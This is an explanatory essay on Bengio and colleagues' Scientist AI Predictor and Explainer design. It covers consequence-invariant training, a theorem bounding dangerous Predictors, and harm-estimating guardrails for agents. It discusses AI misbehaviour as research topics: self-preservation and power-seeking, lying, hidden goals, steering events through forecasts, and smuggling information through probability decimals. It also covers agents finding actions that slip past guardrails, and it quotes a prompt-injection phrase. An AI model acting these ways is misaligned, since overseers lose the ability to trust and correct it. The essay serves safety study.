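An explanation could leave out something that affected the answer even if every statement in it were true. Suppose the council's records on the dying fish include a letter from the mayor blaming the tannery. The system estimates a 61% chance that closing the tannery would help and cites chromium measurements as the reason. If deleting the letter lowers the estimate to 40% but leaves the explanation unchanged, then the letter had raised the estimate by 21 percentage points without being mentioned in the explanation. Researchers could run this version of the hint test on Scientist AI, and accurate probabilities alone would not remove the need for it.

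A stricter design would compute the answer only from the stated reasons. Lyu and colleagues did this for some language tasks by having a model translate a question into a computer program and then running the program, so the answer had to follow from the written steps. Young points out that this works only for questions that can be translated into symbols. It also leaves the translation unexplained. If the model writes a program that ignores the mayor's letter, the program doesn't show why the model left the letter out.

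Leakage could carry over too, because a probability is a score between 0 and 1. Training for truth would discourage it, but only weakly for small changes. Suppose the correct probability of a statement is 95%. Under the usual logarithmic scoring rule, reporting 93% instead adds an average penalty of 0.003 points, while reporting 50% adds 0.49, nearly 150 times as much. If a later stage of the network were also rewarded for accurate answers, and that reward could influence the probabilities, the gain from hiding information in the second decimal place might outweigh the small penalty.

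The remedy from the 2022 bottleneck experiment fits Bengio's approach well. The system could sample many complete sets of statements, answer from each set and average the answers. A statement with a probability of 95% would be true in 95% of the sets. The stage that computes the answer would receive only "true" or "false" for each statement, so it couldn't use information hidden in a probability's decimals, and the average would still reflect the uncertainty. The choice of statements could still carry hidden information, however. If the system included a true but apparently irrelevant statement about rain only when it had already concluded that the tannery was to blame, a later stage could learn to treat the statement's presence as a sign of guilt.

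## 2026: A predictor that separates what people say from what is true

A network can't learn to estimate whether statements are true if its training text doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), Bengio and colleagues propose marking the difference before training. Software would turn the text into records of who said what, and a network called the Predictor would learn to explain those records. Users could then ask it how probable a statement is. A second model, the Explainer, would suggest unobserved statements that might help with the answer.

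### Claims and measurements

As in the 2025 design, the basic unit is a true-or-false statement, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" don't qualify, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" does. Moral claims are also recorded as things somebody said, because people can agree on that even if they disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true or false. Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the system would find the moral truth.

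Every training record would be one of two kinds. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the place and date. Nearly all ordinary text would become communication acts. For example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The system would have to accept that the FAQ said this, but not that the claim is true.

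The two kinds of record have different syntax, and users can write their questions in either one. They use the syntax for communication acts to ask what somebody would say, and the factual syntax to ask what is true. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that ordinary language models can answer only the first kind of question, because even when a prompt asks for a different persona, the model answers with what that persona would say.

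The conversion should also help against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to an AI in a web page or document. The Predictor would receive "Ignore previous instructions" only as a record that some page contained those words. Bengio and colleagues expect only partial protection, since an attacker might still manipulate the converting software or flood the training data.

Mistakes in the conversion could be serious, because Bayesian updating treats every record as certain. Suppose a broken sensor shows zero, and the software records this as the fact "the river contained no chromium on 3 May". No later evidence could then lower that statement's probability. "The sensor showed zero on 3 May" would be a safer record. Bengio and colleagues expect errors to be rare and suggest data checks and more frequent refusals to answer. They list what the conversion must achieve but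 don't provide an algorithm, so nobody can yet measure how often it would go wrong.

### One claim and two reports

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that for questions about psychology, history or what people want, the only evidence is usually communication acts, meaning things people have said or written, and these often contradict each other. A network could learn to predict them well without ever estimating which claims are true. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that whenever the system has to explain a record of someone asserting a claim, the latent variables must include whether that claim is true.

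Suppose a newspaper reports that the treatment tank at the tannery failed in April. Before the report, the probability of a failure was 0.2. The newspaper would report a failure with probability 0.8 if there had been one and 0.1 if there hadn't. By Bayes' rule:

probability that the tank failed = (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 ÷ 0.24 = 0.67

A radio station then reports the same thing. If the station is equally reliable and investigated independently, the probability of getting both reports is 0.8² = 0.64 if the tank failed and 0.1² = 0.01 if it didn't. The probability of a failure rises to 0.128 ÷ 0.136, or 0.94. If the station only repeated the newspaper's report, it adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.67.

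Usually nobody tells the system which of these happened, so "the station copied the newspaper" becomes another latent variable. If copying has a prior of 50%, there are four ways to explain the two reports:

| Tank | Radio station | Prior × probability of both reports | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Copied | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.080 | 43% |
| Failed | Investigated | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.064 | 34% |
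| Did not fail | Copied | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.040 | 21% |
| Did not fail | Investigated | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.004 | 2% |

The tank failed in the top two rows, and their probabilities add up to 77%. The agreement between the reports also raises the probability of copying from 50% to 64%, because a copy always agrees with its original.

Now suppose both reports misspell the manager's name in the same way, which would happen with 90% of copies and 1% of independent reports. The probability of copying rises above 99%, and the probability that the tank failed drops back to 67%. The misspelling has nothing to do with the tank, but it is strong evidence that there was only one investigation.

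This matters most when a claim is popular. Ten independent reports would put the odds in favor of a failure at more than 250 million to one, while ten copies of a single report would leave its probability at 67%. Bengio gives the example of many people saying that the Earth is flat. The system should find it more likely that these people belong to a group that shares a false belief than that they are right, because the first explanation also fits everything else known about the planet.

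The example also shows what the rule adds to ordinary training. After the newspaper's report, an independent radio station would report a failure with probability 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.1 = 0.57. A network trained only to predict reports could learn this 57% without ever computing the 67% probability that the failure happened. Under the rule, the system has to compute its prediction from the probability that the claim is true. If it gave the failure a probability of only 5%, it would expect a second report 13.5% of the time, and training on real reports would push the 5% up. Errors in predicting what people say therefore correct the probability of something nobody observed, which is what Bengio and colleagues mean when they write that latent statements receive training gradients.

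### How the Predictor and Explainer work together

The Predictor estimates the posterior probability of a statement in a given context. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero only when every answer equals the posterior, but they don't give a formula for the objective or a complete training algorithm.

The Predictor can answer directly, in one pass through the network, or with the Explainer's help. If someone asks whether chromium leaked into the river in April, the Explainer might propose "the tank failed" as a relevant statement. The Predictor gives this 77%, and puts the chance of a leak at 90% if the tank failed and 5% if it didn't. The system draws "true" or "false" for the tank many times, with "true" coming up 77% of the time, and averages the resulting answers. The average approaches:

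0.77 × 0.90 + 0.23 × 0.05 = 0.70

With 100 draws, the estimate would typically be off by about 4 percentage points. Sampling is needed for questions that involve many latent statements, but not for a single one.

The Explainer selects which statements to consider, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true. A poor Explainer could miss a helpful statement, but it couldn't make a false one count as true. LawZero's overview calls the pair a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch for a mathematical conjecture. If the Predictor gives the steps a high probability, it can give the conjecture a higher probability than it did at first.

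They also prove that the share of users' questions on which the Predictor makes a confident mistake shrinks towards zero as training continues. At a 10% level, a confident mistake is an answer above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. The proof is only a few lines long because it assumes the hard part, that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions users ask. Even a tiny share of questions could include the few that matter most for safety.

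### Whether direct and averaged answers agree

If all the Predictor's probabilities were correct, both routes would give the same answer, apart from sampling error. A direct answer of 55% about the leak would conflict with the average of 70%, so at least one of the probabilities involved would have to be wrong. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether current language models pass this check without Scientist AI's training.

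Some of the questions were much like the tank example. A model read what one to three sources had reported about a claim and how often each source had been right before. In separate conversations, it estimated the probability of the claim, the probability that one of the sources was careful, and the probability of the claim if that source was careful and if it was careless. Potash averaged over the careful and careless cases and compared the result with the model's direct estimate for the claim. Potash had generated the questions from known probabilities, so both figures could also be compared with the correct answer.

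The table gives the average gaps in log-odds. For probabilities near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Direct answer vs. averaged answer | Direct answer vs. correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
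| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The two best models were almost consistent, with average gaps of less than 2 percentage points, so consistency alone would not set Scientist AI apart. Consistency also does not guarantee accuracy, since GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were about four times further from the correct probability than from each other. Some of that error was unavoidable because some questions described a source's reliability only in words such as "usually".

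Inconsistency was still a useful warning. Depending on the model, direct answers were 2.2 to 4.8 times further from the truth when the two routes disagreed widely than when they nearly agreed. A user can check for disagreement without knowing the right answer. Longer reasoning did not make models more consistent.

In the 25 cases where Gemini's two routes disagreed widely, the averaged answer was better 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, however, the direct answer was more accurate on average in such cases. DeepSeek's mistakes there were mainly about the latent variable, such as whether a source was careful. The Explainer can therefore help only if the Predictor judges latent statements well, which is what the new training is for.

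### Whether facts explain what people say

Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, the best explanations of what people say will usually involve facts about the world. They call this assumption factual latent dominance. Their main argument is that facts tend to cause beliefs and beliefs cause statements, so a model that includes the facts predicts the statements better. A single fact can also explain many statements from different places and in different languages.

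The tank example shows how strong this effect can be. In a model that includes the tank, the probability that ten independent sources all report a failure is about 2%. In a model where each source reports failures 24% of the time for unrelated reasons, it is less than one in a million.

This shows that the reports need a common cause, but the cause could be a rumour instead of a failed tank. Bengio and colleagues count any property of the world other than a communication act as factual, including what people believe. Their assumption could therefore hold even if the system explained most human statements by beliefs, culture and self-interest, and learned little about whether the statements are true. Their best answer is that facts also have to fit each other and the measurements. For example, finding chromium in the river would favour a failed tank over a rumour. This works well for tanks,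 but much less well for subjects with few measurements, which the rule was meant to help with.

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) argues that likelihood, the probability a model gives to its data, is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth, and that a better sign is whether something stays the same across contexts. This would make better prediction of human statements weak evidence that a model has found the facts behind them, but it would strengthen the argument that one fact explains statements in many contexts. The paper also considers the counterargument that a model with enough data from every environment wouldn't need a separate principle favoring what stays the same.

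To test the assumption, Bengio and colleagues suggest reading samples of the Explainer's output and checking whether answers about what is true and what people say fit together across contexts. Finding facts in that output would prove little by itself, since the rule puts them there. A tester would also need to check whether these latent statements affect the Predictor's probabilities. If the Predictor gives the newspaper's report the same probability whether or not the tank failed, the system learns nothing about the tank from training on the report.

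### Whether statements keep their meaning

The design also assumes that a latent statement means what a reader would take it to mean. Data alone often can't establish this, as the identifiability theorem showed for features such as size and brightness. Suppose the system used the words "the tank failed" to mean that the tank was working. It would give this statement a prior of 0.8 instead of 0.2, and it would give a report a probability of 0.1 if the statement were true and 0.8 if it were false. It would predict the newspaper's reports exactly as well as before, but after a report it would show users a 33% probability of failure when the correct figure was 67%.

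Bengio and colleagues reply that the rest of the data would constrain the meaning. The same words appear in measurements, translations, contradictions and other people's claims, and storing one meaning for all of them takes fewer bits than storing a special hidden meaning. For example, if an inspector's measurements had established that a tank failed in 2019, the factual record of that failure would expose the swap. They also point out that language models already understand language well, and that people build new sentences from familiar words. When a statement is ambiguous, they want the Predictor to spread its probability over the possible readings rather than confidently exclude the intended one.

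A smaller shift in meaning would be harder to catch. "The tank failed" might come to mean "most people in town think the tank failed", and the two agree whenever most people are right. Bengio and colleagues propose testing the Predictor with pairs of questions that differ in one respect, such as one that uses factual syntax and one that describes a communication act. They also suggest testing it with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and statements that follow from one another. A system with the shifted meaning could pass many of these tests, because people who think the tank failed will also accept a paraphrase and reject the opposite.

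Another proposed test is to query the predictor in factual syntax about subjects that the training data cover mostly through communication acts. This would be most informative for questions that most people get wrong, if the testers know the answers and have kept them out of the training data.

Bengio and colleagues present both assumptions as unproven premises that need empirical testing. They say their conclusion that the Predictor would be accurate depends on the assumption about meaning.

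### Eliciting latent knowledge

A system might also infer the truth internally but report something else. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center named this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Suppose a network receives data from the tannery's cameras and gauges and infers that someone jammed a gauge to hide a failed tank. If its training rewards it for matching the answers of an inspector who trusts the gauge, it will score better by reporting that the tank is fine. More of this training would only make it better at imitating the inspector.

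Bengio and colleagues reply that a question in factual syntax is about the tank, not the inspector's opinion of it. The Explainer must also name the latent variables it relies on, and their probabilities are used in the final prediction. Because these statements receive training gradients, training should discourage reasons that don't help predict the data.

The Predictor's probabilities must also be consistent, because the objective penalizes contradictions. If it gives "someone jammed the gauge" a probability of 90%, and gives a failed tank a probability of 90% when the gauge has been jammed, then it must give a failed tank at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% overall. To understate the chance of failure consistently, it would also have to understate the chance that someone jammed the gauge, which would make it worse at explaining why the needle hasn't moved for a month.

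The reply is strongest when the answer goes through the Explainer, since a direct answer is a single number with no stated reasons to check. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully solved ELK, because the network could still hold beliefs that it can't put into words or draw conclusions internally that its answers don't reveal. A Predictor that answers "50%" while internally representing the truth isn't overconfident, so their guarantee against confident mistakes doesn't cover this problem. They argue that their safety bound doesn't require a complete solution, because hidden beliefs would lead to serious harm only through many coordinated errors.

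There is some evidence that asking current language models whether they are being truthful works. In 2025, Anthropic had models judge whether their own statements were truthful, including lies that researchers had trained them to tell. The models scored a truthful statement above a lie about 82% of the time. The best method, which used a model trained for honesty as the judge, reached 88%. More complicated techniques, including probing the network's internal activity for truth, did worse than asking. But these tests cover lies that the researchers knew about. Beliefs that a network can't put into words are harder to test for, because researchers have no list of them to check against.

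### What changed from the 2025 design

The Predictor and Explainer replace the world model and inference machine of 2025, and the causal theories are now part of the mathematical definition of the Predictor's target. The posterior still averages over causal models, each a program that can produce the equation for any statement, but no part of the system has to write out such a program. The Explainer can arrange its statements in a small causal graph if that helps, and training would include questions about interventions, possibly generated from pieces of causal graphs.

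This avoids having to generate a complete theory of rivers, factories and town councils, but people lose the explicit theories they could have inspected and compared. The causal models would not always have shown which variable causes which, though. Bengio and colleagues note that their formalism can't distinguish a model in which an object's mass in kilograms causes its mass in pounds from one in which the reverse is true.

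GFlowNets had several possible uses in the 2025 design but have no role in the 2026 paper. Bengio and colleagues cite only two earlier GFlowNet papers, the one by Deleu and colleagues on causal graphs as an early implementation of training towards a posterior, and the one by Hu and colleagues on chains of reasoning as one of the precedents for the Explainer. A GFlowNet could still train the Explainer to propose varied sets of statements, but the arguments for accuracy and safety don't depend on this. The experiments on small causal graphs are therefore only indirect evidence that the Predictor's training would work.

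Readable explanations were a core safety requirement in 2025. In 2026 the Explainer's statements are an optional "interpretability-supporting explanation trace", and the safety bound doesn't assume that anyone reads them.

Questions must still be readable, because users need to ask whether the tank failed or whether an action would cause harm, and the words must mean the same thing to the system as they do to users. Readable reasons now mostly help with accuracy and auditing. The main exception is the reply to ELK, which depends on the system stating the latent variables it uses.

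### Experiments so far

LawZero (2026) announced the paper in July and described it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, with proposed experiments to test them. In November 2026, no paper on LawZero's research page reported such a test of contextualized data, the Predictor or the Explainer.

The one experimental paper on the list is about a different kind of self-knowledge. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read a particular sentence. They either switched off parts of the activity or added random noise. When asked which sentence had been disturbed, the models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two disturbances apart. Developers have switched off parts of models' activity during training, so the researchers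 worry that a model might use this disturbance to recognise that it is being trained. The results are encouraging for ELK because they show that models can put some facts about their internal state into words, but they don't show whether a model's statements about the outside world are honest.

Fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective would be a cheaper test than building the full system. Bengio and colleagues would train the real Predictor from scratch, but they write that such an experiment could provide evidence on whether the approach makes a model safer and better at reasoning. Potash's questions would be convenient for comparing the model before and after fine-tuning, since they test both consistency and accuracy. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

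## 2026: The argument that the predictor will not pursue goals, and its use in agents

An accurate predictor could still be dangerous if some of its answers served a goal of its own. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that an agent needs intelligence, affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) to be dangerous. Developers could therefore reduce the danger by keeping an AI's knowledge narrow, restricting its actions or shortening its planning horizon. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals.

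The 2025 paper's example of a goal-directed system is a chess program, which prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns to fit labels to data has no such preference. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that one could train a classifier to rate chess moves and then play whichever move it rates highest. This would turn the classifier into a chess player without changing the network.

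A defender of the proposal replied that powerful agents are worrying because training selects their outputs for the outcomes they cause, even if people try to prevent those outcomes. A classifier, by contrast, rates a move the same way whether or not anyone plans to play it. On this view, agency is a matter of degree, with a system that takes many actions per second for years and is rewarded according to a company's stock price near one extreme, and a predictor scored directly on its answers near the other. The critic agreed that scoring a predictor this way makes it less agentic but doubted that this would still hold at superhuman ability. Another participant pointed out that if less agentic training needs more computing power to reach the same ability, the extra power might bring back some of the agency.

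The objection is right that a predictor can easily become part of an agent. But the chess player's goal comes from the rule "play the highest-rated move", which anyone can read and change. The 2026 design relies on keeping all goals in code that people can inspect, with none in the network.

### Training that ignores consequences

In his September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces recent misbehaviour by AI agents to both stages of their training. The models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and they pick up those goals along with the patterns in the text. Reinforcement learning then makes behaviour that earned a reward more likely. Staying in operation and gaining control help achieve almost any goal, so a system that gets better at earning rewards may start to protect itself without being asked to.

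Rewarding a system for accurate forecasts instead of pleasing answers would not be enough to keep it from lying. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a system rewarded for all its future forecasts could gain by lying now, if the lie got it more computing power or made the world simpler. A world in which people had killed each other, for example, would be much easier to predict.

The 2026 design therefore requires consequence-invariant training. The objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice of which version to keep must not depend on what a Predictor's answers would cause after deployment. For example, a developer with two versions of a flood forecaster may compare them on past floods, but must not release both for a month and keep the one with happier users, or even the one whose forecasts came true more often, because a forecaster can improve that record by influencing events.

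The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. Training compares such a forecast with the posterior and doesn't reward the effects themselves. Developers can add records of what happened after deployment to the data for a later training run, and earlier answers would then shape that data. But each run uses a fixed dataset and doesn't reward a Predictor for its effect on later training data.

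Publishing a forecast can make it come true. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 30%, but a 90% chance if the forecast is higher, because customers withdraw their money. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be correct, so we can't choose between them by accuracy. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. In the 2026 design, the Predictor instead answers a question with only one right answer, such as how likely the bank is to fail if the system publishes 5%. Separate code then chooses among the forecasts that would be correct if published, using a stated rule such as "pick the one with the lowest risk of harm".

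Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. They consider swaps between future outcomes that are equally likely given the past, such as exchanging heads and tails in every coin toss from tomorrow on. Training is consequence-invariant if every such swap leaves it unchanged, so that a step towards a Predictor that brings about heads is exactly as likely as the mirror-image step towards one that brings about tails. They prove that the Bayesian posterior has this symmetry. A network in training almost certainly won't have it, because its ordinary errors are asymmetric, so they require the symmetry only of the training process.

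The main example shows what a Predictor with this symmetry could not do. A number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals the published forecast, within limits of 25% and 75%. A forecaster could publish 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. Every forecast would be correct, yet the number would drift to 10 and stay near it. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't do this, because swapping up and down must also swap the chances it gives them. If it publishes 75% when the number is at 5, it must publish 25% at −5, which makes the number likely to move further from 10.

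The symmetry doesn't prevent all steering. A consequence-invariant Predictor could still push the number back towards zero from both sides, because that behaviour stays the same when positive and negative are swapped. In general, the protection depends on how many swaps exist for the event in question, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse. They add that consequence invariance is hard to test from a system's answers alone.

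### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Training might also produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, and the main theorem of the 2026 paper bounds that probability. The designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind a guardrail raises the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. Suppose the event has a 1 in 10,000 chance if the system never answers, and the limit is 0.69. The Predictor is then dangerous if its answers raise the chance above about 2 in 10,000.

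The theorem sorts Predictors by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. A loss band contains all Predictors with about the same loss. Two quantities then determine the bound:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the networks' connections are still random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises the dangerous share within any band.

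The theorem states that at every step of training:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof is short. The probability of a dangerous Predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the probability that training is in that band times the dangerous share there. Each dangerous share is at most C_bad times the share before training, which is at most R_shell. The probabilities of the bands add up to 1, so the sum is at most C_bad × R_shell.

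Suppose there are three bands, with dangerous shares per million Predictors:

| Loss band | Probability that training is in this band | Dangerous share before training | Dangerous share during training | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 50% | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Low | 30% | 4 | 8 | 2 |

Here R_shell is 4 in a million and C_bad is 10, so the bound is 40 in a million. The true probability is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 8 = 13 in a million. The bound is higher because it combines the worst starting share with the worst factor, although they come from different bands. An appendix to the paper gives a tighter version that treats each band separately.

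The theorem follows by algebra from the assumption that C_bad exists, and it holds however large C_bad is. If training raised the dangerous share in the low band from 4 in a million to one half, C_bad would be 125,000 and the bound would be 50%, which would give little assurance of safety. The safety case depends on C_bad and the dangerous share before training both being small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly.

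### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. They give the example of a Predictor that acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need 100 manipulative replies per user, and the guardrail would have to wrongly accept all 10,000. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be:

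0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

They present this only as an illustration. The 1% is an invented figure, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence is also implausible here, because a single network produces all the answers. Suppose one Predictor in 10,000 underestimates the harm of slowly making someone dependent on a chatbot. That error alone, without any hidden goal, could cause nearly all 10,000 mistakes, and the dangerous share would then be about 10^−4.

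The appendix replaces independence with a geometric argument. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension per possible question. Only a few of these dimensions, say 1%, matter for a particular harm. If errors point in random directions, about 1% of the total squared error will typically fall on those dimensions. Suppose a Predictor is dangerous only if at least 10% does. With 10,000 dimensions, the appendix's formula puts the share of error directions that are dangerous below 10^−313. With 100 dimensions, the upper bound is only about 1 in 1,400.

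The number of independent dimensions therefore matters a great deal, and a network that reuses the same internal computations for many questions may have far fewer independent dimensions than questions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rarity can also collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions where many networks differ with little effect on the loss.

Their full formula adds three corrections that can make dangerous Predictors more common:

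log of dangerous share ≤ effect of training + effect of initialization + log of the number of harmful patterns − rarity from geometry

They expect that in future systems, the effect of training and the number of patterns will depend on how many coordinated mistakes the harm requires, while the rarity will grow with the number of possible questions, which is much larger. They have not measured these relationships.

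Bengio gave 80,000 Hours a simpler intuition by asking, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" But such a network is harmless mainly because it can't do anything. R_shell also covers the extremely rare random networks that happen to predict as well as a trained one and would be just as capable. Bengio and colleagues state in the paper that they need these networks to be harmless too, and the harmlessness of typical random networks is only weak evidence for that.

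Experiments could refute the claim more easily than confirm it. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors within a narrow loss band, and finding many would show that R_shell is not small. Finding none among 1,000 randomly chosen Predictors would only show, with 95% confidence, that the dangerous share is below about 0.3%. Such sampling could not establish a figure as small as 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues suggest that methods from statistical physics might help estimate how common different kinds of Predictor are.

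For C_bad, they propose comparing Predictors with the same loss. If the gradients or other quantities available during training differ for the dangerous Predictors, training might be favouring those Predictors by accident.

### Goals that training never rewarded

A network can develop a goal that differs from its training objective. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a network may do better by planning an answer than by memorising one for every situation. The goal that guides the planning has to match the training objective only on the training data. Even a model that only predicts the next word can develop a different goal in this way. Similarly, evolution favoured humans who left more offspring, but people pursue aims of their own, such as pleasure, love and curiosity.

 

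Outside researchers appear to have published little about the 2026 bound itself, so the best available way to test it is against the older debate about learned goals. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* criticises the habit of ruling out one way such goals could arise and concluding that they won't arise. Consequence-invariance rules out goals that arise because training rewards a system for its effects on the world, but it doesn't show that goals can't arise in other ways.

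Bengio and colleagues reply that their bound covers dangerous Predictors, whatever makes them dangerous. A network with a hidden goal would still have to underestimate harm on many questions, and they expect this pattern to be rare and expect training to penalise it. This answers the objection that the proof ignores learned goals, but it moves the problem into C_bad. If planning is an efficient way to predict well, training may favour networks that plan, some of which may have harmful goals. Bengio and colleagues allow for accidental effects like this but do not estimate their size.

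The penalty could also be tiny. Suppose a Predictor reports a 1% chance of harm where the posterior gives 90%, but only on one safety question in a million. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, each such error lowers the score by about 3.8 points, or an average of 0.0000038 points per question. The paper requires training to give real weight to safety questions, but the crucial ones may still appear too rarely. The Predictor's lack of memory makes some schemes harder, but it wouldn't prevent a fixed habit, such as understating the harm of anything that helps one company.

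The paper also includes a simpler result that does not rely on C_bad, for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so its guarded deployment becomes as safe as the posterior's would be. The result does not guarantee safety at any particular point before the Predictor gets that close.

### What the proof leaves out

The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so it doesn't cover hazards that don't show up in the data. It also excludes uncoordinated honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, rigged training data and interactions between several Predictors. LawZero concludes from the paper that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. That is plausible when the danger comes from the Predictor's own goals, but a more accurate Predictor would also be more useful to someone planning an attack.

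The proof would also hold for a Predictor that never gave reasons, provided its training met the same conditions. Only the description of the harmful event has to keep its ordinary meaning.

The informal arguments around the proof again use readable explanations. Bengio and colleagues expect that if the system had a hidden goal it could put into words, the goal would appear in the Explainer's statements, where auditors could find it. If a network instead gave innocent explanations while steering its safety answers, they rely on the bound. They also consider that a malicious agent might be the best explanation of some data. People could discover this by asking for explanations, and an honest guardrail would take into account the harm that agent would likely cause.

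### How the guardrail decides

The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. It blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% without the answer and 0.3% with it. The log-odds rise by about 1.1, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that society should set the thresholds, depending on the kind of harm.

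This rule assumes that giving no answer is safe. But a doctor treating an overdose may need an answer immediately, and an agent controlling a chemical plant can't simply stop. Bengio and colleagues write that such cases need a separate analysis or a safe default action.

As in the 2024 explosion game, small risks can add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of the same disaster by 0.01, and the effects added, the log-odds would rise by 10. That would turn a one-in-a-million chance into about 2%, although each answer looked harmless. Even with perfect estimates, the safety argument therefore needs a separate assumption that the whole series of answers stays within the limit. Bengio and colleagues suggest a risk budget shared among the answers but leave the details to future work.

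Companies already use monitors to check AI agents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small monitor may be too weak to catch a clever agent, while a large language model may be too dishonest to trust, like a prison guard who takes bribes. An honest Predictor would address the problem of dishonesty. On the problem of weakness, TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio at LawZero's launch as saying that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent. In the 2026 interview, he said that a guardrail might need less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. Both claims can be true, but nobody has shown how much less computing power a specialised guardrail could use.

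*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection, alongside independent verification and operational controls. For instance, if an agent proposed a software patch, the Predictor could estimate the risk while engineers tested the patch separately and kept a way to undo it. Such checks could catch some errors that the Predictor's estimates miss.

### Building agents from the Predictor

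Bengio conceded to 80,000 Hours that his earlier presentations focused on predictors without hidden goals, while companies and their customers wanted agents. He now plans to use the Predictor first as a guardrail for existing agents and later as the basis of a new kind of agent.

Critics of the earlier proposal had warned that someone could easily turn the predictor into an agent by asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then carrying it out. Bengio now intends to build agents this way, using the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

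Suppose the town council wants to stop the fish deaths and won't accept more than a 5% chance of poisoning anyone:

| Action | Chance of stopping the deaths | Estimated chance of poisoning | Upper end of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a chemical that binds chromium | 70% | 2% | 20% |
| Close the tannery | 61% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Replace the treatment tank | 50% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

An agent that used only the central estimates would add the chemical. If it also considered the uncertainty, it would reject the chemical and recommend closing the tannery.

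The uncertainty matters because an agent that searches through many actions tends to find those whose danger the guardrail underestimates. If a guardrail misses one harmful action in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The 2024 work on harm bounds left this problem open.

Bengio proposes using one network both to choose actions and to predict harm, so that developers control how it learns to do each. They could then prevent it from optimising its choices where its harm estimates are unreliable. He argues that no guardrail could withstand an agent trained separately to defeat it. His approach still depends on recognising where the estimates are unreliable, although he says the mathematical guarantee doesn't formally require this.

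The agent would learn from records of what people and other agents did and what happened next, rather than from rewards for its own actions. Wiblin asked whether such a system might be knowledgeable but clumsy at practical tasks, as earlier language models were at navigating web pages. Bengio expects it to learn practical skills from the records. He also expects good causal explanations to help it in unfamiliar situations, but he acknowledges that researchers still have to build it to find out whether he is right.

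Bengio says the same mathematics can give agents a similar guarantee, but he and his colleagues don't prove this in their July 2026 paper, which doesn't cover agents. They warn that training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure they want to remove. Even a successful proof wouldn't stop an owner from removing the guardrail or telling the agent to look after itself. Bengio thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, and he wants international agreements to address that risk.

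### Cost and progress at the end of 2026

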